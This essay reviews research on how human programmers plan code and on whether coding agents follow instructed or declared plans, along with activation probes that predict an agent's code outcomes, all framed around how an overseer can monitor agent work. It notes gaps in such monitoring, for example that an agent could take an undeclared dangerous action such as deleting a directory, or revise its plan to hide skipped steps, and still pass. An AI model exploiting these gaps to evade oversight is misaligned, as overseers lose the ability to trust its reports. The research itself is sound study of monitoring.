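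In the larger 1989 study, Rist had ten novices write eight Pascal programs each, and found a strong statistical shift from backward development, when they were creating plans, to forward development after they had learned them. *Schema Creation in Programming* (LaToza, 2017), a set of lecture slides on the study, notes that people went back to building from the bottom up when they reused a plan in a new context. In 1991 Rist compared students in a first programming course with students in a second. The more advanced students usually worked forward and from the general to the specific, but the beginners followed no such regular pattern.

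All of this evidence comes from students. Rist also held that experts must build a solution from simple pieces when a problem is hard enough. This follows from the model, but none of these studies tested it on professional programmers.

### A later test with a different way of teaching

The Yale students had learned no standard way to begin a program. *On the Interplay Between Bottom-Up and Datatype-Driven Program Design* (Castro and Fisler, 2016) tested Rist's model on students who had learned one. Their course taught them to start with a template, code that goes through a list item by item and leaves gaps for the computation. They could retrieve at least this template for any problem.

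The students then got a problem that the template alone could not solve. The program receives a list of numbers in which single zeros separate groups, and it has to return the sum of each group, ignoring everything after two zeros in a row. Given 1 2 0 7 0 5 4 1 0 0 6, it should return 3 7 10. The students knew how to go through a list and how to add one up, but the course hadn't yet covered the techniques for doing both at once.

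Castro and Fisler analyzed screen recordings from 25 students, chosen at random from 138. None produced a working program in the roughly 40 minutes they had. All but one began with the template, and most then filled its gaps with focal code for one of the tasks, which fits Rist's model. But students often wrote the focal code as a whole function, such as one that adds up a list, which they had probably learned earlier. Twelve students wrote extra functions that their main function never used. Another student tried to make one function do two jobs, so that it returned a number when it reached the end of the list and a list when it reached two zeros.

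So these students had plans for the parts but not for combining them. An overseer checking on them after ten minutes would probably have been reassured, because the template was correct and the students were working on the right tasks.

The study is a less decisive test of Rist's model. Castro and Fisler couldn't always tell whether a student was remembering a piece of code or inventing it. Backward development is easy to see in a Pascal program, which sets its variables at the top and prints its results at the bottom. The students used Racket, whose programs don't have that layout, so Castro and Fisler also had to decide what "bottom-up" means in that language.

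Vorobeva and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Castro and Fisler of how students moved between thinking about the tasks and thinking about the code. Students who kept going back and forth and adapted their plan struggled less than those who made a high-level plan and translated it faithfully into code, and less than those who went straight to writing code.

### Experts who leave gaps

Rist's model implies that experts should write forward most of the time if they know more plans than beginners. But in 1987 Thomas Green, Rachel Bellamy and their colleague Parker found that experienced Pascal programmers often jumped around in their code. They often wrote the main part of a plan first and came back later for the minor parts, such as a starting value. According to Davies, Green's group found it "extremely rare" for programmers to leave out the main part instead.

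Green's group explained this by the limits of working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. When it fills up, the programmer puts a fragment of code on the screen and stops trying to remember it. Later they must reread the fragment to recover the plan behind it. The group named this cycle "parsing-gnisrap" ("gnisrap" is "parsing" spelled backward).

The programming language mattered too. Experienced Basic and Prolog programmers rarely wrote out of order. Pascal programmers may have done so more often because inserting a new section is harder in Pascal than in Basic, or because Pascal courses had long taught people to outline a program before filling in the details. Neither explanation has much to do with how complete their plans were.

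Davies tested the expert pattern on twenty experienced programmers and twenty second-year students, using keystroke recordings. Three raters identified the plans in each finished program and marked the focal lines. Both groups wrote about the same number of focal lines, an average of 9.4 for the experts and 10.4 for the novices. But the experts wrote them fastest at the beginning and slowed over roughly the first forty minutes as they turned to the supporting lines, while the novices wrote them at a fairly steady rate throughout.

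This is hard to reconcile with Rist's model, in which people start from the focal line when they don't know the plan. Davies argues that experts know their plans so well that the focal line stands out in memory, so they can write it down as a marker and finish the rest later. Another of Davies's experiments supports this. Programmers memorized short Pascal programs and then said whether particular lines had been in them. Experts and intermediates were about equally accurate, but experts recognized focal lines much faster.

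The newer Python study found something similar on a small scale. Most of the novices set up the total and the count together at the start of the rainfall problem, as their courses probably taught them to. The seven experts varied more, and one gave the count its starting value only when the program was nearly finished.

The order in which someone writes code is therefore not enough to tell how much of a plan they have. A programmer who has written only "total = total + number" may have the starting value in mind and not have typed it yet, or, like Rist's student, may not yet know that the line needs one. Matched pairs of problems can help distinguish these cases, because a programmer who invents the plan on the first problem should handle the second differently, but an overseer watching a single piece of work can't make that comparison.

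Davies also asked 36 programmers at three levels of skill to write programs in both Pascal and Basic, and counted how often they left one line to edit another. Beginners mostly moved between lines of the same plan. More experienced programmers did this less and moved between different plans more. Green's group would have predicted that the language mattered, but it made no overall difference. Intermediates and experts did move between plans more often in Pascal than in Basic, and intermediates paused more briefly before these moves. Davies concluded that a language's notation helps most while people are still learning their plans.

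A smaller experiment tested where experts keep the unfinished parts of a program. In *Restricting Manipulations Within a Device Space*, Davies (1992) had ten professional programmers and ten students write an averaging program while repeating strings of five random digits, which takes up working memory. The students' errors more than doubled, but the professionals' hardly changed. Davies took this as evidence that experts use the screen as memory, writing partial code and rereading it when they need it. A simpler explanation is that the professionals had written so many averaging programs that the task required little working memory. An unfamiliar program would have been a better test.

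If Davies is right, though, some of an expert's plan exists only in the unfinished program and in the expert's ability to see what the program still needs. Something similar could be true of a coding agent, which also works from its own earlier text and code.

### Experts on an unfamiliar problem

The averaging and rainfall programs are exercises, and experts have plans for most of what they involve. Larger design problems show what experts do without a ready solution. In 1981 Robin Jeffries and colleagues found that both novices and experts broke a design down from the general to the specific. The novices worked out one part in full detail before starting the next, while the experts developed all the parts together, one level of detail at a time. Beth Adelson and Soloway reported in 1985 that experts also worked from the general to the specific in unfamiliar domains.

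*A Model of Expert Design* (1984), an earlier paper from the same project, describes the process more closely. Adelson, Littman and Soloway asked three designers, each with at least eight years' experience, to design an electronic mail system with seven commands, including read, reply and delete. The design had to be detailed enough for other programmers to write the code. None of the designers had built a mail system before, but all had designed other communication systems.

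The sessions lasted nearly two hours and followed much the same course. For about ten minutes, the designers described how a person would use the system. They spent another ten on assumptions, for example that the number of users would not be fixed. They then began to work out how the system would operate. Their first version was a bare outline, which they made more concrete over the next 80 minutes or so.

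The designers kept all parts of the design at about the same level of detail. One refused to finish any part early because "bet you I'm going to have to change it". The researchers connected this with the designers' habit of running the unfinished design in their heads to see whether it worked. A mental run is difficult if one part is an outline and another is nearly code. The runs also showed the designers which part to expand next, so they discovered the design as they went.

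This seems to conflict with Rist's view that people build upward from small pieces when they lack a plan. The two may be compatible, because the designers already knew the general outline of a communication system and could retrieve it. They also stopped before writing code, so we can't tell from the study how they would have handled a component for which they had no plan. Three people are too few to settle the question, and later studies by Guindon and Visser found that professionals often depart from such an orderly sequence.

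Still, someone who inspected these designs after twenty minutes would have found a list of commands and assumptions and almost nothing about how the system would work. Halfway through the session, they would have found an outline of the whole system with most of the details missing. Asking more questions would have helped only up to a point, because a programmer can fill in the missing lines of a plan they have retrieved but can only guess at a decision they haven't reached.

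Some of the missing details were available, however. When the designers thought of a constraint or possible inconsistency that was too specific for the current outline, they made a note to themselves and returned to it once the design was detailed enough. An overseer would want to see those notes as well as the outline, since they record problems the designer has noticed but not yet solved.

An overseer may also be able to guess which parts of an early plan will change. In 1987 Wayne Gray and John Anderson studied fairly advanced beginners writing a Lisp function, and recorded each time they changed code they had written or a plan they had stated. Davies reports that the programmers were most likely to change the goals that had taken the most planning. They were still learning, so professionals might behave differently. But if the pattern holds for professionals too, an overseer has most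 reason to recheck the parts that took the most planning.

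## Stated plans compared with the work done

An early plan can be wrong both about parts its author hasn't worked out yet and about work the author knows well. For a study published in 1990, Willemien Visser observed one mechanical engineer on the job as he wrote the functional specifications (what the machine has to do) for an automated machine tool. He described his work as following a hierarchical plan, and Visser compared that description with what he did.

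He followed the plan unless another action would take less mental effort at that moment, in which case he did that action first. For example, when information for one part of the specification could also be used for another, he worked on both while he had it in front of him. Thinking about one component also tended to remind him of similar ones. If a planned step was difficult or he lacked the information for it, he could put it off.

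The study covers one engineer, who was specifying a machine rather than writing code. It shows that an experienced professional can give an orderly account of work that is much less orderly, but one case can't establish how common this is. The explanation is also hard to test. If the main evidence that an action was easy is that the engineer chose it, he will always seem to have chosen the easiest one.

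Raymonde Guindon found a similar disorder in software design, also in 1990. She analyzed what three professional designers said as they worked on the control software for a set of elevators. The designers moved back and forth between the overall structure and the details, rather than settling the structure first as a textbook designer would. Sometimes they recognized a solution to a small part and worked it out on the spot, or realized that the system had to do something the brief didn't mention and dealt with that immediately. Guindon argued that this was a natural result of starting with a poorly defined problem, not a bad habit.

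The three designers of the electronic mail system worked in a more orderly way, perhaps because they already knew similar systems. This explanation is only a guess, since each study had just three people. Guindon compared the designers' work with a textbook method, not with a plan they had announced, so her study is evidence more about the order of work than about broken plans.

### Scoring a run against an instructed plan

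Researchers can make Visser's comparison on thousands of recorded runs of coding agents. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and test a software project. Most of their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports that the agent has to resolve by changing the code.

SWE-agent's standard instructions include a plan with four phases: finding and reading the relevant files (navigation), writing a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), changing the code (patch), and running that test and new ones to check the change (validation). People wrote this instructed plan, and it is the same for every bug, so an agent could follow it perfectly and still change any file in any way.

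Four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) attempted 528 tasks under eight versions of the instructions. They ran the standard version two more times, for a total of 21,120 trajectories. All four are well behind the strongest models now available.

A program labeled each action with its phase. Writing or running a new test counted as reproduction before the first change to the code and as validation after it. Running the project's existing tests did not count as part of the plan. Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

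Liu and colleagues then calculated three scores for each run. Let P be the set of phases in the plan and T the set of phases that occur in the trajectory, including any that aren't in the plan. Vertical bars mean "the number of":

```
coverage = |P ∩ T| / |P|
order    = L / |P|
fidelity = |P| / |P ∪ T|
overall  = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. L is the size of the largest set of planned phases that first occur in the plan's order, each at a later step than the one before.

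In one of the paper's examples, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 trying to reproduce the bug and didn't start looking through the project until step 5. It first edited the code at step 8 and began validation at step 10. Listed in the plan's order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Crossing out the 5 leaves 1, 8 and 10, so L is 3 and the order score is 3/4. All four phases occur, so coverage is 1. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is also 1 and the overall score is about 0.91.

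That is a high score for a run that began with the wrong phase and failed to fix the bug. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the order, since the agent kept rewriting its test before it had read the code properly. In another example, the agent read some files, edited one and stopped. It skipped two of the four phases, so coverage is 0.5. The order score is also 0.5, because a skipped phase can't contribute to L. The overall score is 0.63, with each omission counted in both coverage and order.

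The scores also miss other differences between runs. Fidelity counts kinds of action, not how often they occur, so an agent that runs the existing tests once gets the same 4/5, or 0.8, as one that runs them fifty times. Order depends only on when each phase first appears. An agent could go through all four phases in ten steps, spend the next hundred rewriting unrelated files, and still score 1 on everything, because those edits would count as patching.

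### How instructions changed the agents' work

With the standard plan, Devstral-small went through nearly all the phases in order but also ran existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but often skipped phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction when the bug was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. This looks sensible, since the report of an easy bug often includes its location. But it makes the link between compliance and success hard to interpret, because a model that follows the plan mainly on hard bugs will show higher compliance in failed runs even when the plan helps. Successful runs had significantly higher compliance for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, the failed runs were slightly more compliant, though the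 difference could easily be due to chance.

Removing the plan is a better test because the tasks stay the same. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which still worked through much of the standard sequence, presumably because they had learned it in training. The DeepSeek models mostly read some files, made a change and stopped. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, although it had followed the plan least closely when it had one. So a plan can affect an agent's work even when the agent follows it poorly.

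This also limits what compliance can show. Devstral-small may navigate, reproduce, patch and validate because it is following the instructions, or because it would have done so anyway. Only a comparison with the no-plan runs can distinguish these explanations.

Each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without the plan that it had not fixed with it. Much of this was luck, and after Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation, between 4 and 16 of these bugs remained for each model. When they read through the remaining cases, they found that the model with the plan had often written an incorrect test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the code to satisfy it, while without the plan it skipped the test and wrote the correct fix. The researchers suspect that the model may have seen some of these fixes in training.

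Random variation is a problem throughout this study. In three runs with the standard plan, GPT-5 mini had mixed results on 96 of the 497 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 had mixed results on 210. The researchers repeated their comparisons using only the tasks with stable results, and the main findings held.

#### Incomplete and rearranged plans

Liu and colleagues also removed single phases from the plan, and they conclude that a poor plan is worse than no plan. The clearest case was a plan that left out reproducing the bug. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced bugs without any plan, but did so less consistently with this one. Their success fell noticeably, whereas removing the whole plan had reduced it only a little. It seems that leaving a useful step out of a written plan can make a model less likely to take it.

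The conclusion doesn't hold equally for every model and phase. GPT-5 mini did much worse with a plan that omitted validation, but DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drops, but they are weak evidence about planning because the model was reacting to the wording of its instructions, regardless of the plan's quality. When the plan omitted reproduction, it wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 runs, which ended after repeated errors. It did the same in 413 runs when the researchers added a harmless instruction to summarize the changes at the end.

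Adding good advice didn't reliably help either. One version added an instruction to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran these tests and changed little. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, and Liu and colleagues think the long test output distracted it from finding the bug.

In another version, the agents were instructed to patch the code before reproducing the bug. Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first anyway. DeepSeek-V3 more often went straight from reading to patching and fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, but there was no gain on the tasks with stable results. The compliance scores for this version are hard to interpret because the labeling rule, as the paper describes it, counts any new test written after the first patch as validation. An agent that obeyed the instructions might therefore appear to have skipped reproduction.

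#### Reminders and harder tasks

Liu and colleagues suspected that the plan in an agent's instructions loses influence as file contents and error messages pile up after it, so they repeated the plan every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs with the reminders. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely, while the other three complied about as much as before.

The researchers believe the reminders kept the agents from drifting into irrelevant parts of the project. That is plausible, and the compliance scores might not show this effect, because exploring the wrong directory still counts as navigation. But for three of the four models, there is stronger evidence that reminders help than that they help by making the agent follow the plan.

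The last comparison used SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average across the models and plan versions. The DeepSeek models often alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation. In general, the agents gave up early on writing tests to reproduce the bug and relied on the project's existing tests.

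This result comes from only 31 of the 266 suitable tasks. The models solved so few that the researchers kept just those that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. The tasks are both harder and less familiar than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the study doesn't show which difference lowered compliance.

### Plans that agents declare themselves

Comparing an agent's work with an instructed plan shows whether the agent obeyed. A declared plan is closer to what Visser's engineer gave her, because the agent describes the work it intends to do on its current task. In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested declared plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks included the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, website tasks, and tasks in a simulated household called ALFWorld.

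The model first chose one of four kinds of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan can change after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals with smaller steps under them, and a search plan sets out several competing approaches. The model then wrote the plan and worked in the usual way with the plan as part of its input, but nothing forced it to follow the plan.

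The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench runs in which the agent carried out its declared steps in order.

| | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |

Even when plans had three steps or fewer, the agents kept to them less than half the time. The rates were higher on WebArena, one of the two website benchmarks, ranging from 42% to 68%. DeepSeek's apparent recovery on plans of 8 to 10 steps is probably noise, since that figure varied widely between repeated runs.

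#### How strict the matching rule is

A program decided whether each run had followed its plan. It discarded any plan text that didn't describe an action, then tried to match the remaining steps, in order, to the agent's actions. The agent could take other actions in between. A run passed only if every step had a match, so an agent that carried out nine of ten steps got the same result as one that ignored its plan.

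Liu and colleagues' scores give partial credit, so the two studies' numbers aren't comparable. If an agent carried out the first three steps of a four-step plan in order and did nothing else, it would score 0.75 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.83 overall, but it would fail under Oota and colleagues' rule.

The all-or-nothing rule may also help explain why completion falls with plan length. An agent with a 75% chance of carrying out each step in order, however long the plan, would complete 42% of three-step plans, 24% of five-step plans, 13% of seven-step plans and 8% of nine-step plans. Qwen's actual figures are close to these. This is only a rough check because real steps aren't independent of each other, but it means the decline doesn't show that agents lose track of longer plans, which may just give them more chances to miss a step.

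The rule doesn't penalize undeclared actions or check whether an action worked. One ALFWorld plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent tried one countertop, found the mug on another, and then did the rest. The extra trip doesn't count against it, which seems right. But an agent could also take a dangerous undeclared action, such as deleting a directory, and still pass if it carried out every declared step in order.

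People found these judgments difficult too. Two annotators read 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on whether the agent had kept to its plan in 71 of them. That is a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each annotator about as little, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Deciding whether an action is a test or an edit, as Liu and colleagues did, is much easier than deciding whether a series of actions amounts to "identify the location of a pillow". Oota and colleagues didn't repeat the check on SWE-bench, where steps may be even vaguer, so the percentages in the table could be quite inaccurate.

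#### Runs that failed for other reasons

Some agents failed even though they had done what they declared. A sequential plan is one that the agent may change as it works, but the program still compared the work with the original steps, so an agent could fail for revising its plan.

Predefined plans are a fairer test because the list is fixed. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek followed 29.6% of these plans and Qwen 28.2%, compared with 23.0% and 21.4% of sequential plans. So permitted revisions can't explain most of the gap between the plans and the work done.

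Running out of actions might explain more of it. Oota and colleagues limited each run to 24 actions, less than half the length of the median run in Silva and colleagues' study. In one ALFWorld run, the agent planned to take a tomato from the fridge or the countertop, heat it and put it in the garbage can. It found the tomato but spent most of its recorded actions struggling with the microwave and never reached the garbage can, though it still seemed to be trying to carry out the plan.

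### When software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built software that turns each kind of plan into a procedure. For a predefined plan, the software gives the agent one step at a time and doesn't let it change the list. For a hierarchical plan, the software assigns the subgoals to separate workers and combines their results. The agent no longer has to remember to follow the plan, because the software determines what comes next.

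The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench bugs that the agents fixed. In the third column, the model chose the kind of plan for each task. In the last column, the model used a hierarchical plan for every task, which turned out to be the best kind on this benchmark for all three models.

| | No plan | Plan as text only | Enforced, model's choice | Enforced, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
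| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

Writing a plan and leaving the agent to follow it helped only Qwen, while enforcing the plan helped all three models. Gemma fixed twice as many bugs with enforcement. The last column slightly overstates the benefit, because the researchers could identify the best kind of plan only after trying them all.

Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since hierarchical plans generally used more model calls and more text than an ordinary run. To test this for search plans, which try several approaches and pick one, the researchers ran the ordinary agent three times without a plan and had a language model choose the most promising attempt. On SWE-bench, this raised DeepSeek to 41.0% and Qwen to 30.4%, almost as high as enforcing the plan each model chose. In the simulated household, the same method raised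 DeepSeek only from 44% to 53%, while enforced search plans reached 92%. Enforcement therefore clearly helped beyond extra computation in the household, but the evidence is weaker for fixing bugs.

The agents rarely finished their enforced plans. The researchers didn't apply their matching program to enforced runs, since the software guarantees the order of the steps, but they measured how much of each plan the agent finished within its limits. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, and it completed about two. It finished the whole plan on 0.5% of tasks, yet it fixed around 44% of the bugs. Qwen finished 0.2% of its hierarchical plans, and each model finished 1% of its predefined ones.

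Most of the successful fixes must therefore have come from runs that left much of the plan undone. The agents may have fixed the bug early, making the later steps unnecessary, or a worker handling one subgoal may have done most of the job. Either way, the declared plan was a poor description of the work, even though the software kept its steps in order.

The choice of plan carried little information either. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, so that each kind of plan appeared as often as before but was matched to different tasks. The success rates stayed about the same. The models seem to choose some kinds of plan more often than others, largely regardless of the task.

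Well-written plans also did not reliably lead to good results. A language model graded the household plans from 0 to 3, considering only the goal, the available tools and the plan. DeepSeek's unenforced plans averaged 2.84, as high as any other kind of plan it wrote, but it completed only 48% of the tasks with them. Within each kind of plan, the grades had almost no relationship with success.

### Revising a plan and departing from it

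Visser's engineer had reasons for leaving his plan, and an observer could often see them. The scores for agents mostly don't take reasons into account. Suppose an agent declares that it will average some numbers by keeping a total and a count, and that it will check for empty input. It then finds a function in the project that calculates averages and handles empty input. It writes that it will use this function instead, and does so. If another agent declares the same plan but writes the loop without the check and doesn't mention the change, both runs fail under the matching rule.

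The first agent revised its plan, and a reader of the trajectory can see what it found and what it decided to do instead, and can judge whether the change was sensible. The second departed from its plan without explaining why, so the reader can't tell whether it forgot the check, decided against it or ran out of steps. An explanation gives the reader something to check against the rest of the trajectory, though it may not be the agent's real reason and doesn't make the change safe.

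Oota and colleagues partly separated these cases when they measured how much of each plan an agent completed. They told the language model doing the grading to judge an agent by its new plan if it had explicitly revised the old one. This is fairer to the agent that found the existing function, but it can also make the measure almost impossible to fail. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek and Qwen completed 100% of their sequential plans, probably because each revision replaced the steps they hadn't carried out. An agent that dropped the check for empty input from its plan just before skipping it would also get a perfect score.

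## Predicting future work from internal activity

The agents in Oota and colleagues' study rarely carried out the plans they declared, so the model's activations might be a better guide to what an agent will do. Researchers have trained probes on activations to predict whether code will work, sometimes before the model has written any of it, and in one case to predict an agent's next actions.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to neuroscientists who trained similar classifiers on brain scans to find out what information the brain represents at a given moment. Ikutani and colleagues (2021) and Srikant and colleagues (2022) decoded properties of code from the brain activity of people reading it. Srikant's group also compared brains with code models. But neither study decoded a plan for a program that someone had yet to write, which would be the human counterpart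 of reading a coding agent's latent plan.

In 2024, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a language model on simple programs for a grid world. Linear probes on its activations recovered both the state a program had reached and states it would reach later. Those programs were artificial exercises, whereas a coding agent works on a large project that it has only partly read.

### Four properties of an agent's code

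Silva and colleagues looked for similar signals in agents working on real software. They used mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a language model run commands, with the models Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The agents attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all 731 in SWE-bench Pro, which includes programming languages other than Python. Each model had up to ten attempts at each task, with at most 100 steps per attempt, which produced the 22,714 trajectories.

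After every edit, the researchers checked the program for the four properties in the table below. They labeled every token the model wrote from that edit until the next one with the results. They labeled tokens before the first edit with the results for the unedited program.

They saved activations for every fifth token at five of the 40 layers, and trained a separate probe for each layer and property. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

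| | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes the tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The probes generally did better on Qwen than on Laguna, and the middle layers usually gave the best results. The first property was hard to predict on Verified because nearly all the code there parsed, which left few failures to learn from.

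With shuffled labels, every probe fell to about 0.50. This shows that the activations and the labels are related, but not how, because shuffling breaks every link between them, including uninteresting ones. For example, if some languages in a benchmark fail to compile more often than others, a probe that detected only the programming language would also fall to 0.50.

Something like this may have happened on Pro. Laguna's probe for whether the code compiles had an AUC of 0.76 at the first layer, almost as high as its best score. The first layer has done very little processing, so it is unlikely to contain an assessment of a whole program, but it could easily reveal which language the agent is using. When Silva and colleagues applied the Pro probes to Verified, where the code is in Python, the best AUC was about 0.55. Probes trained on Verified did little better, so the comparison isn't decisive.

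The scores for predicting whether tests pass are more convincing. On Verified, the score of Qwen's probe rose from 0.65 at the first layer to 0.83 deeper in the model, which suggests that the probe relies on something the model computes as it processes its input.

### Predictions up to 50 steps ahead

Silva and colleagues then tested whether the activations also predict the state of the code later in the run. They trained separate probes, for values of *k* from 0 to 50, to use the activations at step *s* to predict the label that applied at step *s* + *k*. The table shows the probes' approximate AUC for predicting whether Laguna's code would pass the tests.

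| | Now | 25 steps ahead | 50 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The AUC falls steeply for about 25 steps and then levels off slightly above chance. Silva and colleagues call the distance over which prediction works the "latent programming horizon". They conclude that an agent's activations represent the rough form of its later code well before it makes the edits.

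The predictions don't establish that much, because a label lasts until the next edit, so a "future" label may describe code that the agent has already written. If the agent fixes the bug at step 20 of a 60-step run and never edits the code again, the label at step 55 still describes the result of that edit. A probe at step 30 that looks 25 steps ahead can therefore predict the label correctly by detecting the state of the current code.

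Runs with so few edits are common. Qwen's median run on Verified had one edit, and 38% of all trajectories had fewer than two. The 50-step analysis used only the longer runs, which probably had more edits, so the problem may be smaller there. But persistent labels would also produce the falling curve. A probe that detects only the current state would gradually become less accurate at predicting further ahead, because another edit is more likely to change the label in the meantime.

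Each benchmark task starts with a program that fails some of its tests, so every step before the agent's first edit is labeled "fail". A probe can therefore score well just by detecting whether the agent has made an edit yet.

For example, suppose there are eight steps, four before the first edit and four after it, and the code passes at two of the later steps. The probe gives a low score to the first four steps and the same high score to the last four. Each passing step then ranks above four of the six failing steps and ties with the other two. Counting a tie as half, the AUC is (4 + 1)/6, or about 0.83, even though the probe doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones.

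I chose these numbers for simplicity, but the 50-step analysis does lean toward early steps. Silva and colleagues left out the last 50 steps of every run so that they could compare all the horizons on the same tokens. No run could exceed 100 steps, so the remaining steps all came from the first 50. Laguna's probe for the current label on Pro had an AUC of 0.82 on this sample, compared with 0.73 on the full data. The researchers attribute this difference to the change of test set. A larger share of steps before the first edit could produce it, though the samples may differ in other ways.

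The stage of the run could also help a probe predict further ahead. An agent at step 45 has had more time to fix the bug than an agent at step 5, and it will still have had more time when both are 25 steps further on.

In the appendix, Silva and colleagues check whether the result depends on using only long runs. They repeat the analysis for up to 15 steps ahead, which lets them keep at least 90% of the runs, and find the same pattern. But labels persist in short runs too. A more direct check would use only positions where the agent makes another edit before the target step, and compare the probe with a guess based on the current label and the step number. They don't report this check, but the trajectories are public, so someone else could run it.

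### Difficult tasks and failing runs

Task difficulty could explain why the curve levels off above chance, since an agent that gets a very hard bug at step 1 will probably still have failing code at step 51. On Verified, the AUC at 50 steps is so close to 0.50 that the difference may be noise, but the 0.60 on Pro needs an explanation.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined this problem using some of Silva and colleagues' trajectories. They illustrated it with two bugs in Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent fixed one in nine out of ten attempts and the other in one out of ten. Someone who knows only these success rates can predict, with an AUC of 0.90, which of the 20 runs failed. But every run of the same task gets the same prediction, so the AUC within each task is 0.50.

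The usual AUC, which pools runs from all tasks, is a weighted average:

pooled AUC = *w* × (AUC within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × (AUC between tasks)

Here *w* is the share of pass-fail pairs in which both runs attempted the same task, about 0.0007 for Laguna on Verified. If a probe went from guessing to perfect prediction within tasks, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUC would rise by less than 0.0004. Pooled AUC therefore barely measures how well a probe distinguishes passing from failing runs of the same task.

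Each task had ten attempts, so the researchers could measure the within-task AUC separately. They replayed the first 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns of each run through the model and trained probes to predict whether the run would succeed. This comparison includes only tasks with both successes and failures. There were 174 such tasks for Qwen and, after the researchers excluded long runs to save memory, 142 for Laguna.

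Within tasks, the average AUC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one configuration, a probe on Qwen with an AUC of 0.551, did significantly better than chance. On the pooled measure, a simple predictor based only on how long each Laguna run had lasted so far beat the best activation probe at all four stopping points, but within tasks this predictor was also at chance.

The activations revealed which software project the agent was working on, in some cases perfectly. Silva and colleagues split the data by task, not by project, so the training and test data shared no tasks but could share projects. A probe could have learned that bugs in one project are usually hard and predicted the same for new bugs from that project.

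These results don't rule out foresight. They cover only the first ten turns and concern the final outcome, whereas Silva and colleagues predicted the state of the code a fixed number of steps later. For Laguna, the sample was large enough to exclude a within-task AUC of about 0.55 or higher, but not a weaker signal. Signals may also get stronger later in a run. Predictors based on the agents' visible behavior reached a within-task AUC of 0.656 on these trajectories, but only when they used the whole trajectory, after the run had ended.

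Stronger models may be harder to predict. On another benchmark, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used visible behavior to make predictions about 17 models. The within-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model but below 0.50 for the two strongest. They didn't use activations, so probes might not show the same decline.

#### Transfer to other benchmarks

Silva and colleagues also tested the probes for the current label on a benchmark they weren't trained on. Qwen's probe for passing tests, trained on Pro, had an AUC of 0.78 on Verified, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on Verified. The corresponding AUCs for Laguna were 0.67 and 0.73. Probes trained on Verified and tested on Pro had similar AUCs, 0.77 for Qwen and 0.65 for Laguna. Silva and colleagues take this as further evidence that the probes detect real properties of the program.

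Transfer makes it less likely that the probes learned quirks of one benchmark, but hard tasks may look alike in both benchmarks. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studied transfer in a simpler setting. The researchers had two models write up to ten solutions to each of several hundred programming problems, then tried to predict which solutions were correct without running them. They trained most of their predictors on one benchmark or programming language and tested them on another.

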